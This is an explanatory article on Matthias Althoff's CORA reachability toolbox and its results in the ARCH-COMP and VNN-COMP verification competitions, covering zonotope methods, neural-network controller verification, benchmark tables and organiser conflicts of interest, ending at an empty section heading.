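# Matthias Althoff and the CORA tool in the ARCH-COMP and VNN-COMP verification competitions

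## The two competitions and Althoff's part in them

Matthias Althoff is a professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system, such as an automated car, cannot enter a dangerous state. His group develops CORA (COntinuous Reachability Analyzer), a toolbox for the programming environment MATLAB, and enters it in two yearly competitions. ARCH-COMP compares verification tools for dynamical systems without ranking them, while VNN-COMP ranks tools that verify neural networks. Members of the group also help run both competitions.

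### Reachable sets and enclosures

Engineers mostly check a design by simulating it. Simulation is good at turning up faults, but as Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, point out, nobody can simulate every scenario, so a clean run of simulations guarantees nothing. Reachability analysis treats all scenarios at once. Take a system whose state $x$ (a list of numbers such as positions and speeds) follows a differential equation $\dot{x} = f(x, w)$. The disturbance $w$ is unknown but stays inside a known set $W$. The reachable set at time $t$ contains every state the system could be in at that moment, given every allowed start in $X_0$ and every allowed disturbance:

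$$\mathrm{Reach}_t(X_0) = \{\, \xi(t, x_0, w) \;:\; x_0 \in X_0,\ w(s) \in W \text{ for all } s \in [0,t] \,\}$$

Here $\xi(t, x_0, w)$ is the state at time $t$ of the trajectory that starts at $x_0$ under the disturbance $w$. The system is safe up to a given time limit if no state reachable by then is unsafe.

Many systems also have sudden jumps in their state. A bouncing ball, for example, falls smoothly and then reverses its velocity on impact. Hybrid systems model this with a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equation. A staying condition limits where the system may remain in a mode, a guard condition determines where it may switch to another, and a reset can change the state at the switch. Abate, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, note that a system may stay in its mode even after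 the guard allows it to leave. The switching time is then uncertain too, so a verifier has to cover every possible one.

For most systems of interest, no program can compute the reachable set exactly. Whether a hybrid system can reach a given state is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every system in a finite number of steps. This is true even when the state changes at a constant rate within each mode. Tools therefore compute an enclosure, a set that is certain to contain the true reachable set but is usually larger. They start from the initial set, compute a set that covers all states reached during a short time interval, and repeat this for each following interval.

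An enclosure can prove that a system is safe, but not that it is unsafe. If the enclosure does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the smaller true set inside it, and the property is proved. If it does overlap, the overlap may contain states the system can reach or only states added by the over-approximation, and the enclosure alone cannot show which. A tool can then try again with smaller time steps or split the initial set into pieces. If that fails, it should report "unknown". To report "unsafe", it needs an actual execution of the system that ends in the unsafe set.

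How tight and how cheap an enclosure is depends on the shape used to store it. CORA relies heavily on zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$, its generators, and consists of all points

$$Z = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \alpha_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1 \,\Big\}.$$

The zonotope with centre $(2,1)$ and generators $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ is a parallelogram with corners $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(4,2)$ and $(2,2)$. Its largest first coordinate is $2 + 1 + 1 = 4$. If the unsafe region begins where the first coordinate equals 5, the system is safe at this step. If the unsafe region begins at 3.5 instead, and the true reachable states stop at 3.2, the system is still safe, but the zonotope overlaps the unsafe region, so the tool cannot use it to prove safety.

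Zonotopes are useful because computing the next step takes little computation. A linear system updates its state by multiplying it by a matrix, and multiplying the centre and each generator by that matrix updates the whole zonotope. A matrix that halves the first coordinate turns the example into centre $(1,1)$ with generators $(0.5,0)$ and $(0.5,1)$. A disturbance that can shift the second coordinate by up to 0.2 either way adds one more generator, $(0,0.2)$, and the parallelogram becomes a hexagon. The program never has to list corners, but the number of generators grows as it runs, so tools cap that number, which adds some excess to the set. The cap is one of the settings experts tune before a competition.

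### CORA

Althoff wrote his 2010 dissertation at TUM on using reachability analysis to assess the safety of autonomous cars. The oldest release on TUM's archived download page is CORA 2012, and the page credits the tool to Althoff alone. *An Introduction to CORA 2015* describes a design that CORA still uses, in which users can switch set representations without changing the reachability code and can use the set operations separately for other purposes. The tool has since become a group effort. The 2026 edition of the *Manual*, by Althoff, Kochdumper and three colleagues, covers linear, nonlinear and hybrid systems in continuous and discrete time.

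### How the competitions began

ARCH-COMP grew out of the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH), which first met in Berlin in April 2014. Academic tools could by then handle fairly complex systems but were hard to move into industry, and the organisers wanted a curated set of test problems from both academia and industry. The competition began in 2017 and reached its tenth edition in 2026. Its seven categories include linear dynamics, nonlinear dynamics and, since 2019, systems controlled by a neural network.

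Althoff makes the case for holding a competition in papers written with other organisers, so the reasons are theirs as well as his. Abate and colleagues argue that experiments are the main way to learn which method works, because theory gives no sharp bounds on how long these computations must take. They consider computing time less important than whether a tool can solve an interesting problem at all. They also defend letting participants choose the problems and tune their tools for each one, because every tool then runs in its most suitable configuration.

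The linear-dynamics report for 2026, with Althoff as first author, takes a different view. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) observe that most users have neither the knowledge nor the time to tune such algorithms. They therefore regard randomly generated problems that the developers have not seen beforehand as the best measure of how a tool performs in practice. This standard is more demanding than the overview's and more useful for anyone choosing a tool.

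VNN-COMP began in 2020 for a related reason. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023), verifiers for neural networks had become so numerous and specialised that practitioners struggled to choose between them, and researchers could tune a new method to the test problems in their own paper. The first edition was also friendly, with eight teams and no winner. Each team used its own computers, which had from 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so the results could not be compared. From 2021 the organisers ran all the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost and ranked the tools.

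The two competitions cover different kinds of neural-network verification. VNN-COMP covers open-loop verification, which checks whether a network on its own produces outputs that satisfy a given condition for every input in a given set. A typical case is an image classifier that must keep its answer when each pixel changes slightly. AINNCS, the neural-network category of ARCH-COMP, covers closed-loop verification, where the network controls a system. For example, the network reads a car's state and sets its acceleration, the car moves, and the network reads the new state. In one AINNCS problem, a network adjusts a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds for 5 seconds, so it acts fifty times. If the computed enclosure of the car's possible states includes states the car can't reach, the next round treats them as real, and the excess can grow. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and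 colleagues, 2026) describes the category as complementary to VNN-COMP.

### Who does what

Althoff has a large part in ARCH-COMP. With Goran Frehse of ENSTA Paris, he has edited most volumes of the ARCH workshop's proceedings since the first, which covered 2014 and 2015. The bibliography of Johnson (2023), *ARCH-COMP23 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, lists Frehse as the sole editor of the 2018 volume and two more editors alongside the pair in 2022. EasyChair's listing for the latest volume, *ARCH26* (2026), adds Luca Geretti of the University of Verona as third editor.

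Besides editing, Althoff helps organize the competition and competes in it. ARCH's *Call for Participation* for the 2025 competition lists Althoff and Frehse as general chairs and Althoff as leader of the linear category. The call for the 2027 workshop, ARCH's *14th Int. Workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, again lists both as chairs. Althoff co-wrote the joint overview with ten others, and also co-wrote three of the six category reports in the 2026 volume, those on linear dynamics, nonlinear dynamics and AINNCS. The 2026 reports list Althoff and Maximilian Perschl as the CORA team for linear systems, and Althoff, Lukas Koller and Tobias Ladner as the team for AINNCS.

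Althoff competes in VNN-COMP as a member of the CORA team, whose other members in 2026 are Koller, Ladner and Benedikt Kellner (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Ladner and Koller, younger members of the group, co-authored the competition's 2025 report, and Ladner is joint first author of the 2026 report. Althoff is not an author of either.

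The group also supplies infrastructure. Since 2023 ARCH-COMP has used an automatic evaluation system at a TUM web address, and Johnson thanks Ladner and others in Althoff's group for it. The 2025 VNN-COMP submission site, where teams registered tools and test problems, also had a TUM address.

### Organisers who also compete

An organiser with a tool in the contest could favour it, for instance by steering the choice of problems or running a rival under poor conditions. In ARCH-COMP, the CORA group has become more involved in the judging over time. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University wrote the 2023 report on repeatability, the check that each tool produces its stated results. Ladner is the sole author of *ARCH-COMP’25 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2025), and Holzinger and Ladner, both at TUM, wrote *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026). Althoff and colleagues call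 the evaluation behind their 2026 results "independent". It is independent of the computers on which the tools' authors work, but not of the group that develops CORA.

TUM is not the only group that both helps run the competitions and enters them. Johnson, still listed as evaluation chair for 2027, co-develops a rival tool, NNV. The 2026 VNN-COMP report has nine authors, six of them from teams that competed that year. Most people able to run such a contest also build the tools, so a rule against overlap would leave few organisers. CORA placed sixth among thirteen tools, which does not suggest that the contest was biased in its favour, though it could still have had small advantages.

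Openness is the main safeguard for the results. In ARCH-COMP, a team uploads its tool with a file listing all the software it needs. The TUM server runs the package in an isolated container, on the same hardware as every other tool, and returns the results with a full log. The team can correct its submission and repeat the run before publishing anything. Code and results then go into a public archive, where one script per tool repeats the whole evaluation, so an outsider who distrusts the TUM server can rerun CORA and its competitors elsewhere. Participants can also see one another's solutions during the competition, and Abate and colleagues expect rivals to scrutinize a surprisingly strong result. They report no cheating so far, but they do report several lucky results caused by errors in a model or a specification.

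VNN-COMP has similar protections. The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines through a uniform interface, and they publish the test problems and the result files. In 2026 they also released the evaluation platform, so teams can rehearse the whole procedure on their own servers.

These measures do not catch every error. In 2026, only three of ARCH-COMP's seven categories had tools in the repeatability evaluation. Those were the three in which CORA competes, so its results were included. A more serious problem is that rerunning a tool only confirms that it produces the reported output, and a faulty verifier will produce the same false proof every time. ARCH-COMP does not use certificates, which would let a separate program check a proof, because checking a certificate for these systems can be as hard as solving the original problem. Participants inspect plots of the enclosures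 instead. In VNN-COMP, false proofs are discovered mainly when another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Abate and colleagues describe a sharper test, a pair of nearly identical problems of which one is safe and the other is not. A tool that answers both correctly with the same settings is accurate enough to distinguish them. The hidden random problems in the linear category are similarly demanding, because their unsafe sets lie close to the reachable set. The server creates these problems just before the evaluation, so teams cannot tune their tools to the individual problems in advance. However, Mark Wetzlinger and Althoff, who develop CORA and co-wrote its manual, created the generator.

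## CORA on linear and nonlinear systems in ARCH-COMP

### How a round works

ARCH-COMP leaves most decisions to the competing teams. According to ARCH's *Friendly Competition* (2023), developers in that year's round had until the end of February to join the group for their kind of system, and until mid-March to agree on problems and submit first results. Anyone could propose a problem, and the rule was that everyone should approve it. The linear group discusses proposals in a forum on the ARCH website, which anyone can read after registering.

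Each team then tunes its tool to the chosen problems, sometimes heavily. In one benchmark, three vehicles drive in a platoon and can lose communication at any time. For a distance limit of 50 metres, the CORA team used time steps of 0.02 seconds and allowed 400 zonotope generators per dimension. For the stricter limit of 42 metres, it used steps of 0.009 seconds and allowed 800 generators per dimension.

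Next, the teams upload their packages for the repeatability check. In 2019 the published times still came from the developers' own computers, so Althoff, Bak and colleagues told readers in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019) to allow for processor differences. By 2023 all linear tools ran on the same machine. Holzinger and Ladner describe the 2026 machine as a server with a 64-core AMD processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. After the evaluation chair approves the results, the group publishes a joint report and presents it at the workshop.

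The report contains tables of computing times but no scores or winner. In both 2019 and 2026, Althoff and his co-authors said this was because the problems are too diverse. They add that agreeing on benchmarks took compromises, so the selection may suit some tools better than others. A total score would also hide which methods suit which types of problem, and *ARCH-COMP Statutes* (Frehse, Althoff and colleagues, 2019) names a forum for observing this as the competition's first goal.

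Readers have no agreed way to weigh speed against coverage. In 2026 the only other linear tool was JuliaReach, an open-source package written in Julia. In total, the tables of Althoff, Carraro and colleagues list a time for CORA on 43 of 44 instances and for JuliaReach on 33, not counting runs that check only separate points in time. JuliaReach was faster on 22 of those 33, so either tool could win, depending on the scoring rule. The tables also use the same dash for every missing result, whether the tool ran out of time, lacked a feature or crashed.

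### Enclosing a linear system over one time step

The linear category covers systems of the form $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, where the matrix $A$ describes how the state affects its own rate of change and the input $u$ may be uncertain. Without inputs, a state $x_0$ becomes $e^{A\delta}x_0$ after a time step $\delta$, so multiplying the starting zonotope by $e^{A\delta}$ gives the reachable set at the end of the step. A safety proof must also cover every moment during the step, which takes more work.

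The standard method, which CORA uses, joins the starting set $X_0$ and the end set with straight lines. Real trajectories curve away from those lines, so the method enlarges the result by an error set $E$ that bounds the curvature. It then adds a set $P_\delta$ containing everything the inputs can contribute during the step:

$$R_{[0,\delta]} = \mathrm{conv}\big(X_0,\; e^{A\delta}X_0\big) \oplus E \oplus P_\delta$$

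Here conv denotes the convex hull, the smallest set containing both sets and all straight lines between their points, and $\oplus$ means adding every point of one set to every point of the other. The formula assumes that zero is an allowed input; otherwise, it needs a further correction. A convex hull of zonotopes is usually not a zonotope, so CORA encloses it in one. For the next interval, CORA multiplies the whole set by $e^{A\delta}$ and adds $P_\delta$ again.

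The error set matters most when trajectories bend sharply. Suppose a state moves around a circle of radius 1, covering 0.2 radians per step. The gap between the arc and the straight line joining its endpoints is up to 0.005. Halving the step reduces the gap to about 0.00125, a quarter as much, but doubles the number of steps.

For linear problems without mode switches, CORA now chooses such settings automatically. The algorithm relies on support functions, which give how far a set extends in a chosen direction. To check an upper limit on one coordinate, CORA needs only that coordinate's largest value.

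Users must still choose settings manually for switches between modes. When the time of a switch is uncertain, several successive sets can touch the guard (the condition for switching). CORA first unites these sets and then computes their overlap with the guard using constrained zonotopes, whose coefficients must also satisfy linear equations. Ordinary zonotopes cannot represent most such overlaps exactly.

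### Linear results in 2025 and 2026

The 3D heat benchmark tests how large a system a tool can handle. A block loses heat through one side. It starts cold except for a hot region in one corner, where the temperature is between 0.9 and 1.1. The task is to find the highest temperature that the centre can reach within 40 time units, and to prove that it cannot go even slightly higher. The model divides the block into a grid with one variable per grid point, and versions of the benchmark range from 125 to one million variables.

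The large versions matter because coarse grids overestimate the peak temperature. On the grid with 1,000 points the peak is 0.0297, almost three times the 0.0101 of the finest grid. With 125,000 points it is 0.0116, about 16 percent too high. A proof about a coarse grid is correct for that model, but we can conclude little from it about the block itself.

The times below, in seconds, come from Althoff, Forets and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, and from the 2026 linear report.

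| Variables | CORA 2025 | CORA 2026 | JuliaReach 2025 | JuliaReach 2026 | JuliaReach, discrete time, 2025 | JuliaReach, discrete time, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.77 | 3.04 | 2.87 | 2.60 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| 8,000 | 49.2 | 21.8 | – | – | 97 | 95.6 |
| 125,000 | 2,447 | 1,193 | – | – | 3,217 | 3,180 |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

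JuliaReach was slightly faster on the two small grids, but only CORA covered all moments in time on the next two grids. JuliaReach's discrete-time runs check the temperature only every 0.02 time units, so they prove less. At 125,000 variables, CORA proved the stronger property in less than half the time JuliaReach took.

CORA's progress on this benchmark is recent. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Althoff, Forets and colleagues, 2023) shows that in 2023 it needed 420 seconds for 8,000 variables and had no result for 125,000. For large systems, CORA uses Krylov methods, which approximate the effect of the enormous matrix $e^{A\delta}$ on a vector $v$ within a small space built from $v$, $Av$, $A^2v$ and so on, without computing the matrix itself. In 2023 the team chose a fixed time step by hand. In 2025 the program adapted it, and in 2026 a new automatic algorithm by Perschl and Althoff combined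 Krylov methods with support functions. A faster server is unlikely to explain the latest gain, because JuliaReach's discrete-time result at 125,000 variables hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. On a benchmark in which a spacecraft approaches a target, however, CORA's time for the planned approach rose from 19 to 52 seconds with the same listed settings.

CORA also did better on the hidden random problems, which the organisers consider the best guide to everyday use. In 2025 it solved all five, which had up to 1,000 variables, while JuliaReach solved three and took about two to eight times as long. In 2026 CORA solved all six, the largest of which had 5,000 variables, each in under 50 seconds. The table lists JuliaReach times for only the three smallest. Its time of 779 seconds for the problem with 100 variables is doubtful because, according to the accompanying note, JuliaReach crashed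 on that problem.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. There is only one problem of each size, and luck plays a large part. In 2026, for example, CORA needed 37 seconds for the problem with 100 variables but 27 seconds for the one with 5,000. The generator also gave all the systems strong damping, so the effects of the starting state fade quickly. CORA has an algorithm built for this purpose, whereas JuliaReach used a simple loop that halves the step size until the proof succeeds or the step becomes too small.

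On other benchmarks, which tool is faster depends on the details of the problem. One benchmark models a beam with very little damping that is clamped at one end and pulled at the other. With 2,000 variables and an uncertain but constant load, JuliaReach took 3.7 seconds in 2026 and CORA took 37. When the load could vary over time, JuliaReach took 869 seconds and CORA took 68.

The largest gap in running time is on a 51-variable model of a car's powertrain. For the hardest version, CORA needed 227 seconds and JuliaReach 0.009 seconds. JuliaReach's time steps were 20 to 300 times longer, which explains only part of the roughly 25,000-fold difference. The tables for linear systems don't list the widths of the enclosures, so they don't show whether CORA's extra computation produced a tighter result.

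### Nonlinear dynamics

In a nonlinear system, $\dot{x} = f(x)$, no single matrix moves every state forward. CORA's basic answer is to approximate the system by a linear one, separately for each time step, and to bound the error. Around a point $x^*$ in the current set,

$$f(x) \in f(x^*) + J(x^*)\,(x - x^*) \oplus L,$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the first derivatives of $f$ and the set $L$ encloses everything the linear part leaves out. As Immler, Althoff and colleagues (2018), in *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report*, explain, CORA treats this error as an uncertain input. The linear method then applies, and the enclosure remains valid for the original system.

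$L$ has to hold for every state reached during the step, but those states depend on $L$. Immler and colleagues describe how SymReach, a C++ implementation of the same procedure, handles this circularity. It assumes a bound on the error, computes a tentative reachable set, and then computes the actual error on that set. If the assumed bound covers the actual error, SymReach accepts the step. Otherwise it splits the starting set in two and tries again.

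The linearisation error grows quickly with the size of the set. The Laub-Loomis benchmark, a model of enzyme activity with seven variables, contains the term $-0.8\,x_2x_3$. If both variables can deviate from their centres by up to $W$, linearising this term leaves an error of up to $0.8W^2$. Making the box ten times as wide, from $W = 0.01$ to $W = 0.1$, raises this maximum a hundredfold, from 0.00008 to 0.008. For large sets CORA therefore uses a slower method that approximates $f$ by a polynomial and can represent curved, non-convex sets.

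*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest nonlinear results. In the Laub-Loomis benchmark, the tools must prove that $x_4$ stays below a limit for 20 time units, starting from boxes of three sizes. The limit is 4.5 for the two smaller boxes and 5 for the largest. Four tools computed enclosures for the full period. Each cell gives the computing time, followed by the width of the final enclosure in $x_4$, where smaller is better.

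| Tool | $W = 0.01$ | $W = 0.05$ | $W = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 24 s; 0.004 | 99 s; 0.029 | 299 s; 0.21 |
| CORA | 9.3 s; 0.004 | 17 s; 0.042 | 248 s; 0.060 |
| DynIbex | 12 s; 0.01 | 29 s; 0.40 | 1,820 s; 2.07 |
| JuliaReach | 1.1 s; 0.003 | 0.7 s; 0.019 | 0.9 s; 0.031 |

JuliaReach is clearly the best of the four here. For the largest box it was about 275 times as fast as CORA, and its enclosure was half as wide. CORA used linearisation for the two smaller boxes and the polynomial method for the largest, so its time jumped from 17 to 248 seconds while the width grew only moderately.

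Two other tools used different methods. PRoTECT proved safety for all time in 4.4 seconds by finding a barrier certificate, a function whose values show that no trajectory can enter the unsafe set. This method produces no enclosure to measure. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, covered only the first 0.1 time units.

The results were reversed on another benchmark, which tests whether a power grid returns to normal after a brief fault and combines differential equations with algebraic ones. Only CORA solved it, in 299 seconds. JuliaReach has no method for such mixed systems, and DynIbex covered only half a second of the required five. The benchmark comes from a 2014 paper by Althoff, which makes CORA's success less surprising. The two problems are a good argument against ranking the tools, since adding more power grids or more enzyme models would change the winner.

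The nonlinear report also contradicts itself about CORA. Geretti and colleagues write that numerical problems kept CORA from finishing a benchmark with two coupled oscillators in a reasonable time. But their table lists a CORA time of 571 seconds, and their notes describe how the team split the starting set into 13 parts to obtain that result.

### From seven linear tools to two

In 2019 seven tools entered the linear category: CORA, CORA/SX, HyDRA, Hylaa, JuliaReach, SpaceEx and XSpeed. CORA/SX was a port of CORA's basic zonotope algorithm to SpaceEx, so the seven tools used slightly fewer than seven independent methods. By 2023 the field was down to three: CORA, JuliaReach and a newcomer, Verse. Only CORA and JuliaReach entered in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

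Althoff and his co-authors do not explain the decline in their 2025 and 2026 reports. A general loss of interest in ARCH-COMP would not explain it well, because the nonlinear category had six tools in both 2018 and 2026 and dipped only slightly in between. According to the abstracts in EasyChair's *ARCH-COMP24* (2024), that year's competition had five nonlinear tools and two linear ones. The organisers have become more modest about the linear results. They called them "one of the most complete assessments of tools" of this kind in 2019 and 2023, but have left that phrase out of the abstracts since 2024.

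CORA's result at 125,000 variables shows that a problem of that size can be solved, however many tools compete. But a comparison of two tools can't show how CORA ranks among linear verifiers in general, and other tools may be able to solve problems that neither of these can. For example, neither has solved the heat benchmark with a million variables, yet the competition took that benchmark from a 2019 paper by Bak, Tran and Johnson whose title refers to verification "with up to a billion dimensions". Bak's tool Hylaa competed in 2019 but no longer does.

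The remaining teams also learn from each other. In 2025 JuliaReach had no result for the platoon that can lose communication at any time. CORA solved it with continuization, a technique Althoff helped develop, which replaces the switching system with a single continuous one with uncertain parameters. JuliaReach adopted the technique in 2026 and solved both versions in 22 and 180 seconds, while CORA took 8 and 25. This is a benefit of a friendly competition, but it makes the two tools less independent as checks on each other, because a mistake in the theory behind continuization would now affect both.

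## CORA on systems steered by neural networks: the AINNCS category

### One turn of the loop

In AINNCS, a neural network controls a machine or vehicle that follows differential equations, usually nonlinear ones. At regular intervals, the network computes a control input from the system's state, and that input stays fixed until the next one. CORA encloses the states the system can reach, using a method that Althoff, Kochdumper, Schilling and a fourth colleague developed in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022).

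In each period, CORA first encloses every control input that the network could produce for the states in the current set. It then treats the input $u$ as an extra state variable that does not change during the period:

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u, w), \qquad \dot{u} = 0$$

This is an ordinary nonlinear system, so CORA can enclose its motion with the methods it uses in the nonlinear category. At the end of the period it discards $u$, keeps the enclosure of $x$ and repeats the procedure.

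Both steps add some excess, which carries over into the next period. In the CartPole benchmark, a network balances a pole on a moving cart and acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the excess can grow over 500 periods.

### Enclosing one neuron

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it. A common choice is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the possible sums are all positive or all negative, ReLU is a straight line over that range and CORA can evaluate it exactly. If the range includes both positive and negative values, CORA has to approximate ReLU and bound the error.

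Suppose the sum $x$ lies between $-1$ and $2$. The line $\frac{2}{3}x + \frac{1}{3}$ is never more than $\frac{1}{3}$ away from the true output:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}x + \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} \;\le\; \max(0, x) \;\le\; \tfrac{2}{3}x + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

At $x = 0$, for example, the true output is 0 and the line gives $\frac{1}{3}$, while at $x = 2$ the true output is 2 and the line gives $\frac{5}{3}$. For any range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the slope is $u/(u-l)$, and the offset and the largest error both equal $-ul/(2(u-l))$. CORA applies the line to the whole set and adds a generator, here of length $\frac{1}{3}$, to cover the error.

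A parabola fits the bend better. For the same range, a formula in the paper gives $\frac{2}{9}(x+1)^2$. The true output is then at most $\frac{2}{9}$ below the curve and $\frac{1}{8}$ above it, so the band of possible outputs is about half as wide as the band around the line. But squaring a set multiplies the number of terms needed to describe it, and this happens in every layer, so in a deep network CORA has to simplify the set repeatedly or use straight lines in some layers.

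### Keeping the state and the control input together

A zonotope has straight edges and cannot follow a parabola. Polynomial zonotopes can, because they allow powers and products of the factors:

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_{i} \Big(\prod_{k} \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big) g_i + \sum_{j} \beta_j h_j \;:\; \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1, 1] \,\Big\}$$

The exponents $E_{ki}$ are whole numbers. With one factor $\alpha$, the points $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$ form an arc, and the tightest upright box around it is mostly empty space. Each factor $\beta_j$ appears in only one term, and CORA uses these factors for approximation errors.

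Letting the state and the control input share factors is just as important for closed-loop verification. Suppose a system with $\dot{x} = u$ starts with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and a network outputs $u = -x$ and holds it for one second. The state always ends at zero. A tool that stores only the two ranges must also allow for $x = 1$ together with $u = 1$, so it computes a final range of $-2$ to $2$, and a stabilising controller appears to make the system less stable. If the tool stores $x = \alpha$ and $u = -\alpha$, the two cancel. If enclosing the network adds an error of 0.1, so that $u = -\alpha + 0.1\beta$, the state ends between $-0.1$ and $0.1$.

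Ordinary zonotopes can also preserve a linear relationship like this one if the tool tracks the shared factors. Polynomial zonotopes extend this to curved relationships, which are common when both the network and the system are nonlinear.

In tests by Kochdumper and colleagues, this method was faster than the other tools on all but two benchmarks. On a model of a car, it took 3 seconds, while JuliaReach took 93 and Sherlock took 526. But the other tools' times came from earlier papers, so the computers may have differed, and the competition gives a fairer comparison.

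### Simulate first, then prove

CORA uses the same routine for most AINNCS benchmarks. It first simulates random runs and checks whether any of them violates the required property. If none does, it computes the reachable set and tries to prove the property. If one does, it runs reachability analysis on that single run to confirm the violation.

The confirmation is necessary because a simulator only approximates the true trajectory, so a simulated run might barely cross a limit that the true trajectory stays within. In 2022 CORA still reported violations from simulations alone, while JuliaReach already used sets to confirm the violations it reported. The CORA team described the extra step in the 2023 report by Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues.

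Trying simulation first saves time when a controller is faulty, because one run that violates the specification is enough to disprove it. It also means that when CORA returns "unknown", no violation occurred in the random runs, but the enclosure was too loose for a proof.

### The category since 2019

In 2020, its second year, AINNCS had four tools and seven benchmarks (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*, 2020). CORA did not compete that year, but NNV already used it to enclose nonlinear systems. CORA itself entered in 2022, when the category had four tools and ten benchmarks. It settled all but one of the ten without splitting the starting set (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, 2022).

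Only three tools took part in 2023. In 2024 the category grew to five tools and 12 benchmarks. The 2024 edition was the sixth, as the main text of *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) states, although the abstract calls it the eighth. The eighth took place in 2026.

GoTube, which joined in 2024, marked almost every safe instance as verified, including CartPole, which no other tool has solved in full. Its guarantees were statistical, with 90 percent confidence, but the report used the same tick for them as for mathematical proofs. GoTube did not return in 2025, when immrax joined. NNV dropped out in 2026, which left CORA, JuliaReach, immrax and CROWN-Reach, a tool from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

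The 12 benchmarks have stayed the same since 2024, so progress is easy to track. CORA's biggest improvement was on the quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. CORA needed 3,943 seconds for this benchmark in 2022 on the team's own computer. On the shared server, it needed 215 seconds in 2024, 30 in 2025 and 33 in 2026. Progress across the category has since slowed. Among the tools that returned in 2025, only CORA solved an instance it had not solved before, and in 2026 the set of solved instances hardly changed. Sasaki and colleagues suggest larger networks and harder requirements for future editions.

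### Results in 2026

CORA's 2026 results cover 23 instances, of which it verified 14, falsified 7 and left 2 unknown. These totals make its performance look somewhat better than it was.

One of the 14 proofs, for CartPole, holds only for a smaller set of starting states. The team shrank the range of each of the four state variables to 40 percent of its original width, which leaves $0.4^4$, or about 2.6 percent, of the original volume. CORA's table lists this result as verified, with an asterisk. JuliaReach also proved two properties for smaller starting sets, but its table lists both as unknown. By JuliaReach's convention, CORA would have 13 proofs and 3 unknowns.

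Another eight of the 23 instances come from a single benchmark, in which networks advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. The full task is to prove safety for every acceleration the pilot might choose. Tools may instead assume that the pilot always chooses the middle value or always the worst one, and CORA's team used this simplification. CORA does not support this type of system, so the team wrote a separate algorithm, which took less than a quarter of a second per instance. Without this benchmark, CORA has 11 proofs, 2 falsifications and 2 unknowns.

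CROWN-Reach proved all 13 properties that CORA proved in full, plus one more, and both tools found the same seven violations. Neither tool was consistently faster. The table shows the harder problems.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown, 5.6 s | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
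| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result listed | unknown |
| CartPole | proved for smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown | no result listed |
| Navigation, standard controller | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |

CORA did best on the quadrotor. The model has 12 state variables, six of which start anywhere between $-0.4$ and $0.4$. The network has to bring the drone to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds and keep it there. CROWN-Reach proved this by splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces, which took about a hundred times as long as CORA's proof. JuliaReach's enclosures were too loose to prove it unless each of the six ranges was a hundred times narrower.

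The result was the opposite for the double pendulum, where a network has to keep two linked rods within set limits for one second. CROWN-Reach proved that it does after splitting the starting set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach did so with 72. CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds without an answer. The settings may be more to blame than the method, because CORA can also split sets and did so for the navigation task. Sasaki and colleagues do not say whether the CORA team tried it here. The benchmark's name is also misleading, because the "more robust" controller is the one that fails, although it has to meet a stricter requirement.

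No tool has proved the docking benchmark for its full starting set. A spacecraft approaches another one and must stay below a speed limit that becomes stricter as the distance shrinks. With position $(s_x, s_y)$ and $n = 0.001027$, the requirement is

$$\sqrt{\dot{s}_x^2 + \dot{s}_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 2n\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}$$

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this requirement, the only nonlinear one in the category. The starting set also seems to contribute. At the closest starting position, $(70, 70)$, the speed limit is about 0.403 and the fastest allowed starting speed is about 0.396. This margin is under 2 percent, so the proof fails if the enclosure is even slightly too large. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities, which leaves a much wider margin. CORA has the further problem that its reachable set grows out of control during the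 40 seconds, while the simulated runs remain stable.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

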